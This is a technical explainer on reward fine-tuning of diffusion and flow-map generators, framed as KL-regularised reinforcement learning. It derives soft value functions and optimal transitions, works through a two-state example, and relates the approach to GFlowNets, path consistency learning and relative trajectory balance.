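# Reward fine-tuning of generative models as value-based reinforcement learning

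## Samplers, rewards and value functions

Reward fine-tuning is a second round of training for a generative model. Pre-training first fits the model to a large collection of data, such as photographs, protein structures or crystals, until its samples resemble that collection. Fine-tuning then adjusts the same weights so that the samples also score well under a reward function $r$, which assigns a number to each finished sample. This score may be a prediction of how much people will like an image, or how tightly a molecule will bind to its target. Because the only supervision is the score, with no target samples, the task is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose actions to collect reward.

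Much of reinforcement learning relies on the value function, an estimate of the reward still to come from a given state. The generative models that people fine-tune with reinforcement learning turn noise into a sample over many steps, and only the finished sample can be scored. A value function for such a model would estimate that final score from the unfinished sample at each step.

### From noise to data

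A sampler of this kind starts from a vector of Gaussian noise, $x_0$, and ends with a finished sample, $x_1$. Time $t$ runs from 0 at the noise end to 1 at the data end, though much of the diffusion literature uses the opposite convention. The intermediate state $x_t$ is the partly generated sample at time $t$.

A diffusion model makes the trip in many small random steps. In pre-training, engineers corrupt real data with increasing amounts of noise and train a network to undo the corruption a little at a time. To generate, the sampler feeds its current state to the network, which returns a mean, and then draws the next state from a narrow Gaussian around that mean:

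$$x_{k+1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_k, t_k),\ \sigma_k^2 I\big).$$

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this as refinement from coarse structure to fine detail. Because every step adds fresh noise, two runs from the same starting vector produce different pictures.

A flow model keeps the random start and drops the randomness afterwards. A network supplies a velocity field $b_t(x)$, the direction and speed of a sample at position $x$ and time $t$, and the sample follows the ordinary differential equation

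$$\dot{x}_t = b_t(x_t), \qquad x_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

Training pairs a random noise vector $x_0$ with a random data point $x_1$. The network learns to predict the velocity of the straight line between them, $x_1 - x_0$, from a point $(1-t)x_0 + t x_1$ on that line. Many such lines cross at any one point, so the best prediction under squared error is their average velocity. Noise vectors that follow this average velocity end up with the distribution of the data.

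*Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (Mirafzali and Marinescu, 2026) explains that, under mild conditions, every diffusion has a matching flow with the same distribution of states at each time, and that adding noise to any flow preserves these distributions if the drift is corrected. However, a diffusion can reach many endpoints from a given state $x_t$, while a flow can reach only one. This difference matters when defining the expected reward from $x_t$.

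Computers solve the flow equation in small steps, $x_{t+h} \approx x_t + h\,b_t(x_t)$. Each step takes one network evaluation, and a good sample takes tens to hundreds of steps. A single step of length 1 fails because the state at $t=0$ is pure noise and carries no information about which data point it will become, so $b_0(x) = \mathbb{E}[x_1] - x$. Whatever noise it starts from, the step lands on $\mathbb{E}[x_1]$, the average of the whole dataset, which for photographs is a blurry image.

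A flow map gets around this by learning the completed journey instead of the momentary direction. It is the solution operator of the equation, a function that takes the state at time $s$ to the state the flow would reach at time $t$:

$$X_{s,t}(x_s) = x_t = x_s + \int_s^t b_u(x_u)\,du.$$

In *How to build a consistency model*, Boffi, Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden (2025) have the network output $v_{s,t}$, the average velocity over the jump from time $s$ to time $t$. Adding $(t-s)\,v_{s,t}$ to the starting state gives the state at time $t$. As the length of the jump goes to zero, the average velocity becomes the instantaneous velocity, $v_{t,t} = b_t$, so the same network gives both the map and the velocity field.

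Flow maps obey a composition rule, $X_{s,t} = X_{u,t} \circ X_{s,u}$: a jump from $s$ to $u$ and then from $u$ to $t$ arrives where the direct jump arrives. The equation has only one solution through any given point, so a stop along the way cannot change the route. A one-dimensional case makes it concrete. If the data are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, the exact flow map from noise to data multiplies its input by 3. The map from $t=0$ to $t=\tfrac12$ multiplies by about 1.58, the map from there to the end by about 1.90, and the product is 3 again. (The single big increment above would have sent every input to 0.)

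A flow map samples quickly because its weights encode the integral that an ordinary flow has to compute for every sample, so it can generate with the single call $X_{0,1}(x_0)$. The training signal comes from a slower teacher model or, in self-distillation, from the map's own velocity field and its own shorter jumps. The trained map is still an approximation, and splitting the path into two or four jumps often improves the result. In *WTF?!*, Mammadov, Huang and colleagues (2026) used HPSv2, a learned predictor of human preference, to score a text-to-image flow map before any fine-tuning. It scored 0.228 with one evaluation, 0.255 with four and 0.274 with fifty. By contrast, the quality of consistency models, an earlier design that only jumps straight to the data end, degrades beyond one or two steps, according to *Align Your Flow* (2025).

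### Raising the reward without ruining the samples

If reward fine-tuning only maximised the expected reward $\mathbb{E}_q[r(x)]$ over all distributions $q$, the optimal $q$ would put all its probability on the highest-scoring sample. Even with a perfect reward, the generator would make only one picture. In practice, most rewards are networks fitted to human ratings or to measurements, and they are reliable only near their training data. An unconstrained optimiser will find unusual inputs on which they are wrong, a problem usually called reward hacking.

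*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) tests separately for over-optimisation and collapse. It detects over-optimisation through weaker agreement with the prompt and lower scores from a preference model not used in training, and collapse through a shrinking perceptual distance between samples. *Accelerating inverse materials design using generative diffusion models with reinforcement learning* (2025) describes fine-tuning a crystal generator towards a density of 18 grams per cubic centimetre. Without a penalty for leaving the pre-trained model, the generator could drift so far that it no longer produced chemically reasonable structures.

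That penalty is the standard remedy. Call the pre-trained sampler the base model and its output distribution $p$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right]$$

is zero when $q$ and $p$ agree, grows as $q$ favours samples that $p$ makes rarely, and is infinite if $q$ makes things that $p$ never would. With a reward scale $\lambda > 0$, the task becomes to maximise $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_q[r] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. Write $Z = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{\lambda r(x)}]$ and $p^*(x) = e^{\lambda r(x)}p(x)/Z$. Then

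$$
\begin{aligned}
\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_q[r] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) &= \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log \frac{e^{\lambda r(x)}\,p(x)}{q(x)}\right] \\
&= \log Z + \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log \frac{p^*(x)}{q(x)}\right] \\
&= \log Z - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*).
\end{aligned}
$$

Only the last term depends on $q$, and it is zero exactly when $q = p^*$. So the best distribution is the reward-tilted distribution $p^*$, which is the base model's distribution multiplied by $e^{\lambda r}$ and normalised. Many papers instead weight the penalty, using a coefficient $\alpha$ or $\beta$ equal to $1/\lambda$.

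Suppose the base model makes two samples equally often, and their rewards are one unit apart. After tilting, the odds between them are $e^\lambda$ to 1, about 2.7 at $\lambda = 1$ and 148 at $\lambda = 5$. Two samples with equal rewards keep their original odds at every $\lambda$. The tilt only reweights samples the base model can already produce. If two samples earn the same reward and the base model almost never makes one of them, the fine-tuned model will almost never make it either, which *GARDO* (2025) treats as a failure mode. How bad that is depends on how far one trusts the reward. When the reward is an unreliable proxy, the penalty is meant to keep the model close to the base model's frequencies.

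If the reward is bounded above, one can sample from $p^*$ without fine-tuning by drawing from the base model and keeping each sample with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, point out that this rejection sampling becomes very inefficient when the base model seldom produces high-reward samples. That is usually why people want fine-tuning.

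The choice of $\lambda$ involves a trade-off. According to Lai and colleagues, a weak penalty reduces diversity and encourages reward hacking, while a strong one keeps the reward low. In the experiments in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026), raising the KL weight past a certain range slowed training, held back the reward or made the run unstable. Alternatives to the KL penalty include transport penalties, which penalize moving samples but not reweighting them. The output distribution of a many-step sampler is hard to compute, so in practice, as *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) explains, developers replace the KL term on finished samples with KL terms on the individual steps. The problem then involves a sequence of choices, which can be described in the terms of reinforcement learning.

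### Decision processes, V and Q

In a decision process, the state $s$ describes the current situation, the action $a$ is the choice made there, the transition rule gives the next state $s'$ (perhaps at random), and the reward $r(s,a)$ scores that step. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. For a text-to-image sampler, *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) defines the state as the noisy image, the time and the prompt together. The action is the network's prediction at that step, and the only reward comes at the end, when the reward function scores the finished image.

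The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected total of future rewards from $s$ under the policy $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the first action is $a$ and the policy takes over afterwards. The two determine each other:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V^\pi(s')\big], \qquad V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[Q^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

Substituting one value function into the other gives the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. Later rewards are usually discounted in processes with no fixed end, but a sampler stops after a set number of steps, so it doesn't need discounting. For the best possible policy, a maximum replaces the average over actions, $V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a)$. The maximum makes the equation nonlinear, and *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes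 that it then has no closed-form solution in general, so algorithms have to iterate.

It matters a lot which policy the value refers to. Suppose a two-step sampler can reach halfway state A or halfway state B. From A it finishes with reward 1 or reward 0, on a fair coin toss. From B it always finishes with 0.4. For the sampler as it stands, $V(A) = 0.5$ and $V(B) = 0.4$, nearly a tie. If fine-tuning may pick the second step freely, $V^*(A) = 1$ and A wins easily. The KL penalty leads to something in between, the soft value function

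$$V_t(x) = \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda r(X_1)} \mid X_t = x\big],$$

where the expectation runs over the base model's random process; it has a soft Bellman equation of its own, in which $e^{V}$ and not $V$ averages from one step to the next. At $\lambda = 5$, after division by $\lambda$ to return to the reward's scale, A comes out at 0.86 and B at 0.4. So "how good is this half-finished sample?" has no answer until somebody specifies how the sampler will finish it, and at what price for straying from the base model.

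### Learning values or adjusting probabilities

Value-based methods learn $V$ or $Q$ and derive the policy from it. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Methods in Character Animation* (2022) describes the usual method for large problems, which is to turn the Bellman equation into a training loss. The loss is large when a network's value for one state is far from the reward plus its value for the next state. Once the values are good, the policy takes the action with the highest $Q$.

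Policy-gradient methods leave that estimate out. They run the current policy, record the total reward $R$ of each run, and shift the action probabilities along

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\Big[R \sum_k \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)\Big].$$

Actions from runs that paid well become more likely, and at no point does anyone need to know how good a particular state was.

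When there are fifty denoising steps and one score at the end, the policy gradient credits every step with the same $R$, including any that made the picture worse. Only averaging over many runs separates the helpful steps from the harmful ones. A good value function would show which steps improved the picture, but a bad one is worse than none because the sampler will steer towards the value network's errors. The policy gradient also requires action probabilities, which a flow map lacks because it maps each state to a single output. *Flow-Map GRPO* (2026) constructs random policies around the deterministic map to solve this problem.

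The distinction between policy-based and value-based methods is blurry. Actor-critic methods update a policy by gradient but also train a critic, a separate network that predicts the value of a state. Murphy (2024) classifies them as policy-based in *Reinforcement Learning*. If the reward is differentiable, a third option is to backpropagate from the reward through the sampling steps to the sampler's weights, which requires neither action probabilities nor a learned value.

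*Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (Potaptchik, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) states that optimal alignment with a reward, by steering or by fine-tuning, requires estimating the value function. Yet policy-gradient methods raise rewards without estimating one. The disagreement may be mostly about the word "optimal", since raising the reward is a much weaker result than sampling from the reward-tilted distribution. For a sampler that goes from noise to data in a single jump, it is also not obvious which intermediate states the value function would describe.

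The question is whether a fine-tuned sampler contains or needs a value function over its intermediate states. It contains one if the difference between its steps and the base model's steps determines a function of state and time that satisfies a Bellman equation for the reward. It needs one if every training method that can reach the intended output distribution has to estimate how good a half-finished sample is.

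## Writing the sampler as a decision process and deriving its value function

A diffusion sampler becomes a decision process when we treat each denoising step as a decision. Let the sampler take $K$ steps, and let $x_k$ now denote the intermediate sample after step $k$, so that $x_0$ is still the noise but $x_K$ is the finished sample. The state of the process is again $x_k$ together with the time $t_k$ and the prompt. It includes the time because the same blurry shape may lead to a good sample with forty steps left but not with two. It includes the prompt because a partial image of a dog is a poor start if the prompt asks for a violin. We omit the prompt from the formulas below for brevity, but every quantity in them depends on it.

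In their 2024 tutorial, Uehara and colleagues choose the simplest possible action, the next state itself. The policy draws $x_{k+1}$ and the process moves there. The transitions are therefore known in advance, whereas a robot has to learn how the world responds to its actions, and all the randomness is in the policy. The only reward is still the final $r(x_K)$. Since an action and the state it leads to are the same, the action value of moving to $x_{k+1}$ is the state value of $x_{k+1}$, and one function serves as both $V$ and $Q$.

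Write $p(x_{k+1}\mid x_k)$ for the base model's step and $q(x_{k+1}\mid x_k)$ for the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning then maximises

$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\lambda\, r(x_K) - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid x_k)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x_k)\big)\Big].$$

When both steps are Gaussian with the same variance $\sigma_k^2$, each penalty is $\|\mu_q-\mu_p\|^2/2\sigma_k^2$. Moving the mean by one standard deviation of the step's noise gives a penalty of $1/2$, so a step with more noise can move the sample further for the same penalty.

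Penalizing each step may not be equivalent to placing a single penalty on finished samples. If both samplers start from the same noise distribution, the step penalties add up to the KL divergence between their distributions over whole paths. This divergence is at least as large as the one between finished samples, because it also includes differences in the paths that lead to the same sample. The extra penalty could in principle pull the best sampler away from the reward-tilted distribution.

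### Solving from the last step backwards

Suppose the sampler stands at $x_{K-1}$ with one choice left. It should maximise $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_q[r(x_K)]$ minus one KL term, which is the problem whose solution is the reward-tilted distribution, with $p(\cdot\mid x_{K-1})$ in the role of the base distribution. So the best last step is the base step multiplied by $e^{\lambda r}$ and normalised, and the best achievable score is the logarithm of the normaliser:

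$$V_{K-1}(x) = \log \int p(x'\mid x)\, e^{\lambda r(x')}\,dx'.$$

Now go back one step. Whichever $x_{K-1}$ the sampler moves to, the most it can collect from there on is $V_{K-1}(x_{K-1})$. The choice at $x_{K-2}$ is therefore the same problem again, with $V_{K-1}$ where $\lambda r$ used to be. Repeating this back to the start, with $V_K = \lambda r$, gives the soft Bellman equation and the optimal transition:

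$$e^{V_k(x)} = \int p(x'\mid x)\,e^{V_{k+1}(x')}\,dx', \qquad q^*(x'\mid x) = p(x'\mid x)\,e^{V_{k+1}(x') - V_k(x)}.$$

The best sampler multiplies the base model's probability of each possible next state by the exponential of that state's value. Subtracting the current state's value, $V_k(x)$, inside the exponential makes the probabilities sum to one.

Substituting the Bellman equation into itself until it reaches the last step gives

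$$V_k(x) = \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{\lambda r(x_K)}\mid x_k = x\big],$$

the soft value function. It was defined as an average over the base model's own runs, and it turns out also to be the highest score, net of penalties, that any sampler can reach from $x$. This is unusual. The ordinary Bellman equation needs iteration because of its maximum, but here one can compute the value of the best sampler without having found it, by running the old one and averaging.

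Uehara and colleagues take the argument from entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, where the penalty keeps a policy close to a reference policy. They trace that field to work such as the maximum-entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues (2008) and the soft Q-learning of Haarnoja and colleagues (2017). Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024), in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*, cite Todorov (2006) and Kappen and colleagues (2012) for the case of known, deterministic transitions, which applies here. Jaques and colleagues were already fine-tuning sequence models with a KL penalty in 2017. The diffusion literature's contribution is to identify the reference policy with the pre-trained denoising step.

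The optimal transition isn't specific to fine-tuning either. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, use the same formula as the target for methods that steer the sampler while it runs, without changing the weights. Guidance and fine-tuning then differ in whether the computation happens during sampling or training.

### A sampler with two intermediate states

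A small case shows all the pieces. From a single starting state, the base model moves to A or B with equal probability. From A it finishes with a good output 20% of the time, and from B 60% of the time. Choose the reward scale so that $e^{\lambda r}$ is 4 for a good output and 1 for a bad one. Then

$$e^{V(A)} = 0.2\times 4 + 0.8\times 1 = 1.6, \qquad e^{V(B)} = 0.6\times 4 + 0.4\times 1 = 2.8,$$

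and the starting state has $e^{V_0} = 0.5\times 1.6 + 0.5\times 2.8 = 2.2$. The optimal transition gives A a probability of $0.5\times 1.6/2.2 = 0.364$.

| Intermediate state | Base probability | $e^{V}$ | Fine-tuned probability | Good outputs from here, before | Good outputs from here, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.364 | 20% | 50% |
| B | 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.636 | 60% | 85.7% |

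The share of good outputs rises from 40% to 72.7%. Reweighting the finished outputs directly gives the same share, $0.4\times 4/(0.4\times 4 + 0.6\times 1)$, as expected. Most of the gain comes from the second step, because if the sampler changed only its choice between A and B and then finished as before, it would produce good outputs 45.5% of the time.

The optimal sampler still visits A more than a third of the time, although B is clearly better. Avoiding A altogether would increase the penalty by more than it increased the reward, and a run through A can still end with a high reward.

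### What the product over steps leaves behind

Multiply the optimal transitions along a whole path. Every intermediate value appears twice, once with a plus sign as the next state and once with a minus sign as the current one, so all of them cancel except the first and the last:

$$q^*(x_1,\dots,x_K\mid x_0) = p(x_1,\dots,x_K\mid x_0)\; e^{\lambda r(x_K) - V_0(x_0)}.$$

The reweighting depends only on a path's two endpoints, so fine-tuning doesn't change the relative probabilities of paths that lead from the same noise to the same image. The optimal sampler therefore incurs no penalty for changing paths between fixed endpoints, and the step penalties remain a concern only through the term $V_0(x_0)$.

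With a single starting state, that term is a constant, $\log Z$, where $Z$ is the normaliser of the reward-tilted distribution. *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (Deleu, Nouri et al., 2025) proves the result in this setting. But a diffusion sampler starts from random noise, and the value $V_0$ can differ from one noise vector to another. Uehara and colleagues handle this by treating the draw of the noise as one more decision, with its own penalty. The optimal sampler then draws $x_0$ with probability $p(x_0)\,e^{V_0(x_0)}/Z$, which supplies the missing factor, so the finished samples follow the reward-tilted distribution. A sampler that keeps its Gaussian start gives no extra weight to noise with high $V_0$, so its outputs are biased unless $V_0$ is the same for every noise vector, which a memoryless schedule ensures.

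With the noise draw included, the intermediate states follow a tilted distribution too. Write $p_k$ for the base model's distribution of $x_k$. Uehara and colleagues show that the fine-tuned sampler's distribution at step $k$ is $p_k(x)\,e^{V_k(x)}/Z$, with the same $Z$ at every step. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution of an earlier state given a later one:

$$\frac{p_k(x)e^{V_k(x)}\;p(x'\mid x)\,e^{V_{k+1}(x')-V_k(x)}}{p_{k+1}(x')\,e^{V_{k+1}(x')}} = \frac{p_k(x)\,p(x'\mid x)}{p_{k+1}(x')}.$$

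All the value terms cancel, so the right-hand side is the base model's backward conditional. Fine-tuning changes which pictures the sampler makes, but it does not change the distribution of noisier versions that could have preceded a given finished picture.

### Reading values off the sampler

Taking logarithms of the optimal transition gives

$$\log \frac{q^*(x_{k+1}\mid x_k)}{p(x_{k+1}\mid x_k)} = V_{k+1}(x_{k+1}) - V_k(x_k).$$

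The left side depends only on the two samplers, and both densities have simple formulas when the steps are Gaussian. So the weights of the base model and of an optimally fine-tuned model are enough to compute the soft value function, up to a constant for each prompt, without training a critic. In the two-state example, the log-ratios are $\log(0.364/0.5) = -0.32$ for A and $\log(0.636/0.5) = 0.24$ for B. They differ by 0.56, which is $\log 2.8 - \log 1.6$.

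The reward of a finished sample settles the constant. Adding up the log-ratios from step $k$ to the end and rearranging gives

$$V_k(x_k) = \lambda r(x_K) - \sum_{j=k}^{K-1} \log\frac{q^*(x_{j+1}\mid x_j)}{p(x_{j+1}\mid x_j)}.$$

This holds for every completion. A run from A that ends well gives $\log 4 - \log(0.5/0.2) = 0.47$, and one that ends badly gives $0 - \log(0.5/0.8) = 0.47$. Estimating $V(A)$ from the base model requires averaging over many runs, but a single run from the optimal sampler is enough to compute it.

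There is a catch for real diffusion models. A Gaussian multiplied by $e^{V}$ is usually no longer a Gaussian, so a network that outputs only a mean can't represent the optimal step exactly. Uehara and colleagues treat the value as linear over one short step, in a derivation they describe as heuristic. The optimal step is then approximately a Gaussian with the old variance and the mean

$$\mu_p(x_k) + \sigma_k^2\,\nabla V_k(x_k).$$

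The fine-tuned network encodes the value gradient in the shift of its mean. This approximation is less accurate in a chain of very few steps, because each step is wide enough for the gradient to change within it.

### Samplers that are not optimal

The log-ratio formula is derived from the optimal transition, which no real training run reaches exactly. Suppose a poorly fine-tuned sampler goes to B 90% of the time and then finishes just as the base model would. Its log-ratios for A and B differ by $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$, almost four times the true difference in value. The estimate of $V(A)$ also depends on which completion is used. Since the second step hasn't changed, its log-ratio is zero, and the formula gives $V(A)$ as 1.39 after a good ending and 0 after a bad one, while the true value is 0.47.

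The log-ratios can fail to give the intended value function in two ways. First, they may not be differences of any function. If they add up to different totals along two routes between the same pair of states, no assignment of values to states can fit both. Second, the totals may agree, but the log-ratios may encode the value function of a faulty reward, as they do when the sampler is exactly optimal for that reward.

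When text is generated one token at a time, there is only one route to each sentence, so the log-ratios always add up consistently. Every fine-tuned language model with the same support as its base is therefore optimal for some reward, namely the logarithm of $q/p$ for the finished sentence. Consistency doesn't show that this is the intended reward, so one has to compare the two. Diffusion paths cross and merge, so a fine-tuned diffusion model can fail the consistency test, though passing it still doesn't identify the reward.

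How wrong can a nearly optimal sampler be? Assume a single starting state, or a noise draw that counts as a decision. The algebra that produced the reward-tilted distribution works equally well for whole paths, and gives

$$\log Z - J(q) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\text{path})\,\|\,q^*(\text{path})\big).$$

The clumsy sampler above scores $J = 0.41$, while the best possible score is $\log Z = 0.79$, so its path divergence is 0.38. The divergence between finished samples is no larger than this. A sampler whose score is close to $\log Z$ therefore has nearly the right outputs, and its log-ratios are nearly right on average along the paths it takes. That average gives little weight to rarely visited states, where the encoded values may be far off. Measuring the gap also requires $\log Z$, which is unknown for large image models.

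### The same equations from flow networks

A second line of work arrived at these formulas without starting from rewards and penalties. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a sampler trained to draw objects in proportion to a positive score $R(x)$. GFlowNets were first applied to molecules, which the sampler builds from nothing by adding one fragment at a time. The partly built and finished molecules form a graph with no cycles, and the training method models sampling as fluid flowing through this graph from the empty molecule to the finished ones. At each state in between, the flow in equals the flow out, and the amount that reaches a finished object $x$ is $R(x)$.

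Write $F(s)$ for the flow through a state and $F(s\to s')$ for the flow along an edge. A sampler that picks each next state in proportion to the outgoing flow,

$$P_F(s'\mid s) = \frac{F(s\to s')}{F(s)},$$

will finish at $x$ with probability $R(x)/Z$, where $Z$ is the total flow. One can also trace the fluid upstream. The backward policy $P_B(s\mid s') = F(s\to s')/F(s')$ is the fraction of the flow into $s'$ that came from $s$. Equating the two expressions for the edge flow gives the detailed balance condition, $F(s)\,P_F(s'\mid s) = F(s')\,P_B(s\mid s')$, or

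$$\log P_F(s'\mid s) = \log P_B(s\mid s') + \log F(s') - \log F(s).$$

This has the same form as the optimal transition, with log-flow in place of value. For some years, though, GFlowNet papers described the resemblance as only partial. Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning usually rewards a policy for its entropy instead of penalising its distance from a base model. With that bonus, the optimal policy makes the probability of each path proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The probability of an object is the sum over all paths that lead to it, so objects with more paths are sampled more often for the same reward. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) gives this probability as proportional to $n(x)R(x)$, where $n(x)$ is the number of paths to $x$, and concludes that this defeats the purpose of sampling in proportion to $R(x)$.

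Deleu and colleagues (2024) illustrate the bias with three molecules built from two possible first fragments. One fragment can grow into molecule 3 or 4, and the other into molecule 4 or 5. If all three molecules have the same score, each should appear a third of the time. But two of the four paths end at molecule 4, so the entropy-regularised policy makes it half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each.

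The answer is to change the reward. Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, fix a backward policy in advance and pay $\log P_B(s\mid s')$ at every building step, then $\log R(x)$ at the end. In the three-molecule case, a uniform backward policy assigns probability one half to each of molecule 4's two parents. Each path into it now earns an extra $\log\tfrac12$, so the two paths together count as one, and all three molecules come out at a third. With this reward and an entropy weight of 1, the soft Bellman equation reads

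$$V(s) = \log\sum_{s'} P_B(s\mid s')\,e^{V(s')}.$$

At a finished object, $V(x) = \log R(x) = \log F(x)$. If $V = \log F$ holds for all the states that follow $s$, the sum on the right is the total flow out of $s$, so $V(s) = \log F(s)$ too. Applying this step backwards through the graph proves the paper's theorem that the soft value of a state is its log-flow and the optimal policy is the GFlowNet's forward policy.

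The objection therefore holds for the uncorrected reward but not for reinforcement learning in general. Tiapkin and colleagues explain that early experiments seemed to confirm it because they gave no reward for intermediate steps and did not hold the entropy weight at 1, either of which biases the policy. With the correction, a soft Q-learning variant called Munchausen DQN converged faster on grid problems than three standard GFlowNet losses when all of them used a uniform backward policy. When the GFlowNet losses could also learn their backward policy, one of them sometimes overtook it. On a molecule task with about $10^{16}$ states, Munchausen DQN found more distinct high-scoring molecules than any of the three.

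How the correction is split along a path matters less than its total. Deleu and colleagues prove in the 2024 paper that any fixed backward policy works, as long as the corrections along each path add up to the logarithm of its backward probability. The backward policy must stay fixed because it is part of the reward, so learning it would change the target during training. *Optimizing Backward Policies in GFlowNets via Trajectory Likelihood Maximization* (2024) also requires a fixed backward policy when it concludes that any entropy-regularised algorithm can train a GFlowNet.

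### Why diffusion fine-tuning needs no correction

The multiple-path objection doesn't apply to diffusion models, even though infinitely many paths lead to every picture, because their penalty is a KL divergence from a base model and not an entropy bonus. An entropy bonus weights all paths equally and so counts them. The KL penalty weights each path by its base probability, and summing those weights over all paths to $x$ gives $p(x)$, the factor that the reward-tilted distribution should contain. The doctoral thesis *Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, 2024) proves this for general graphs with the uncorrected reward.

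According to the thesis, an entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a uniform base policy only when every state offers the same number of options. The two differ at each state by the logarithm of that number, which changes the objective if it varies from state to state.

The change of penalty also changes what the flow corresponds to. In a diffusion model the natural backward policy is the fixed noising process used in pre-training. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Diversity-Preserving Diffusion Alignment via Gradient-Informed GFlowNets*, write detailed balance once for the base model and once for the fine-tuned model. Both models share the noising process, so it cancels when they subtract one condition from the other. What remains is

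$$\log\frac{q(x_{k+1}\mid x_k)}{p(x_{k+1}\mid x_k)} = \log \tilde F(x_{k+1}) - \log \tilde F(x_k),$$

where $\tilde F$ is the fine-tuned model's flow divided by the base model's. The base flow at step $k$ is proportional to $p_k(x)$ and the fine-tuned flow to $p_k(x)\,e^{V_k(x)}$, so $\log\tilde F$ is the soft value function up to a constant. Log-flow alone equals the value in the entropy-regularised problem; under a KL penalty it is the difference of two log-flows that does. The subtraction assumes that the base model exactly reverses its noising process, which a trained network only approximates. The derivation by backward induction never mentions a noising process and doesn't need the assumption.

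Liu and colleagues differentiate the log-ratios for the steps into and out of $x_{k+1}$ with respect to $x_{k+1}$. At the optimum, the first gradient equals the value gradient at $x_{k+1}$ and the second equals its negative, so the two must sum to zero. This condition involves only the two samplers, so one can test it without a value network. It tests only whether the log-ratios are consistent, and the reward enters through a separate condition at the last step.

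### Path consistency

The fact that every completion of an optimal sampler implies the same value can also serve as a training rule. For any stretch of path from step $m$ to step $n$, the optimal pair of value function and sampler satisfies

$$V_m(x_m) + \sum_{k=m}^{n-1}\log\frac{q(x_{k+1}\mid x_k)}{p(x_{k+1}\mid x_k)} = V_n(x_n).$$

Path consistency learning, which Nachum and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains a value network and a policy together by minimizing the squared difference between the two sides. The paths can come from any sampler that explores widely enough. The condition is also sufficient, meaning that only the optimal value function and policy satisfy it. If it holds for each individual step, with $V_K = \lambda r$, then exponentiating it and integrating over the next state recovers the soft Bellman equation, since the probabilities $q$ integrate to one.

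GFlowNet researchers had a loss of the same form, sub-trajectory balance, which compares the flows at the two ends of a stretch of path with the forward and backward probabilities in between. In the 2024 paper, Deleu and colleagues prove that the path consistency loss, with the corrected reward, is exactly $\alpha^2$ times the sub-trajectory balance loss, where $\alpha = 1/\lambda$ is the weight on the entropy bonus. The factor appears because reinforcement learning usually measures values on the scale of the reward, where $V = \alpha\log F$, while the GFlowNet loss uses plain logarithms. A stretch of one step gives the detailed balance loss, and a stretch covering the whole path gives the trajectory balance loss.

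Their experiments broadly agree with the proof. On six problems of reconstructing evolutionary trees, they measured the correlation between each tree's log-probability and its reward. On the fourth problem, trajectory balance reached 0.9178 and path consistency learning 0.9177. On the first, trajectory balance reached 0.78 and path consistency learning 0.74. Since the losses are proportional, that gap presumably comes from differences between the training runs rather than the objectives.

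In 2024, Venkatraman and colleagues proposed relative trajectory balance, a version of trajectory balance for fine-tuning a base model. They presented it as an alternative to KL-regularised reinforcement learning, which they said gave inaccurate results. Their evidence was a two-dimensional test in which the base distribution was an even mixture of 25 Gaussians and the target weighted them unevenly. Relative trajectory balance recovered the target, while a policy-gradient method with a KL penalty missed some of the clusters. In the 2025 paper, Deleu and colleagues show that the relative trajectory balance loss is equivalent to the loss of Trust-PCL (2018), a form of path consistency learning with a KL penalty. The two losses again differ only by a factor of $\alpha^2$, this time with no reward correction, so relative trajectory balance is itself a form of KL-regularised reinforcement learning.

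Confusion over the word "reward" explains much of the failed comparison. In GFlowNet papers it means the positive score $R$, which corresponds to $e^{\lambda r}$. The policy-gradient baseline used this exponential in place of $r$, so its target contained an exponential of an exponential. In the two-state example, the same mistake would replace weights of 4 and 1 with $e^4$ and $e^1$, making the share of good outputs 93% instead of 72.7%. After Deleu and colleagues corrected the reward and gave the baseline the same exploratory samples, it matched the target as accurately as relative trajectory balance. They still expect the consistency loss to have clearer advantages on harder problems.

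When the training paths come from the current sampler, the gradient of relative trajectory balance is the same as the KL-regularised policy gradient, up to a constant factor and the choice of baseline. This assumes that the gradient ignores how the paths depend on the sampler's weights, as GFlowNet training normally does. The baseline is the number that each method subtracts from the returns to reduce noise. The policy gradient typically uses the average over the current batch, while relative trajectory balance uses its running estimate of $\log Z$. A method derived from a value function can therefore make the same updates as one derived without it. Tiapkin and colleagues report the same relation for ordinary trajectory balance.

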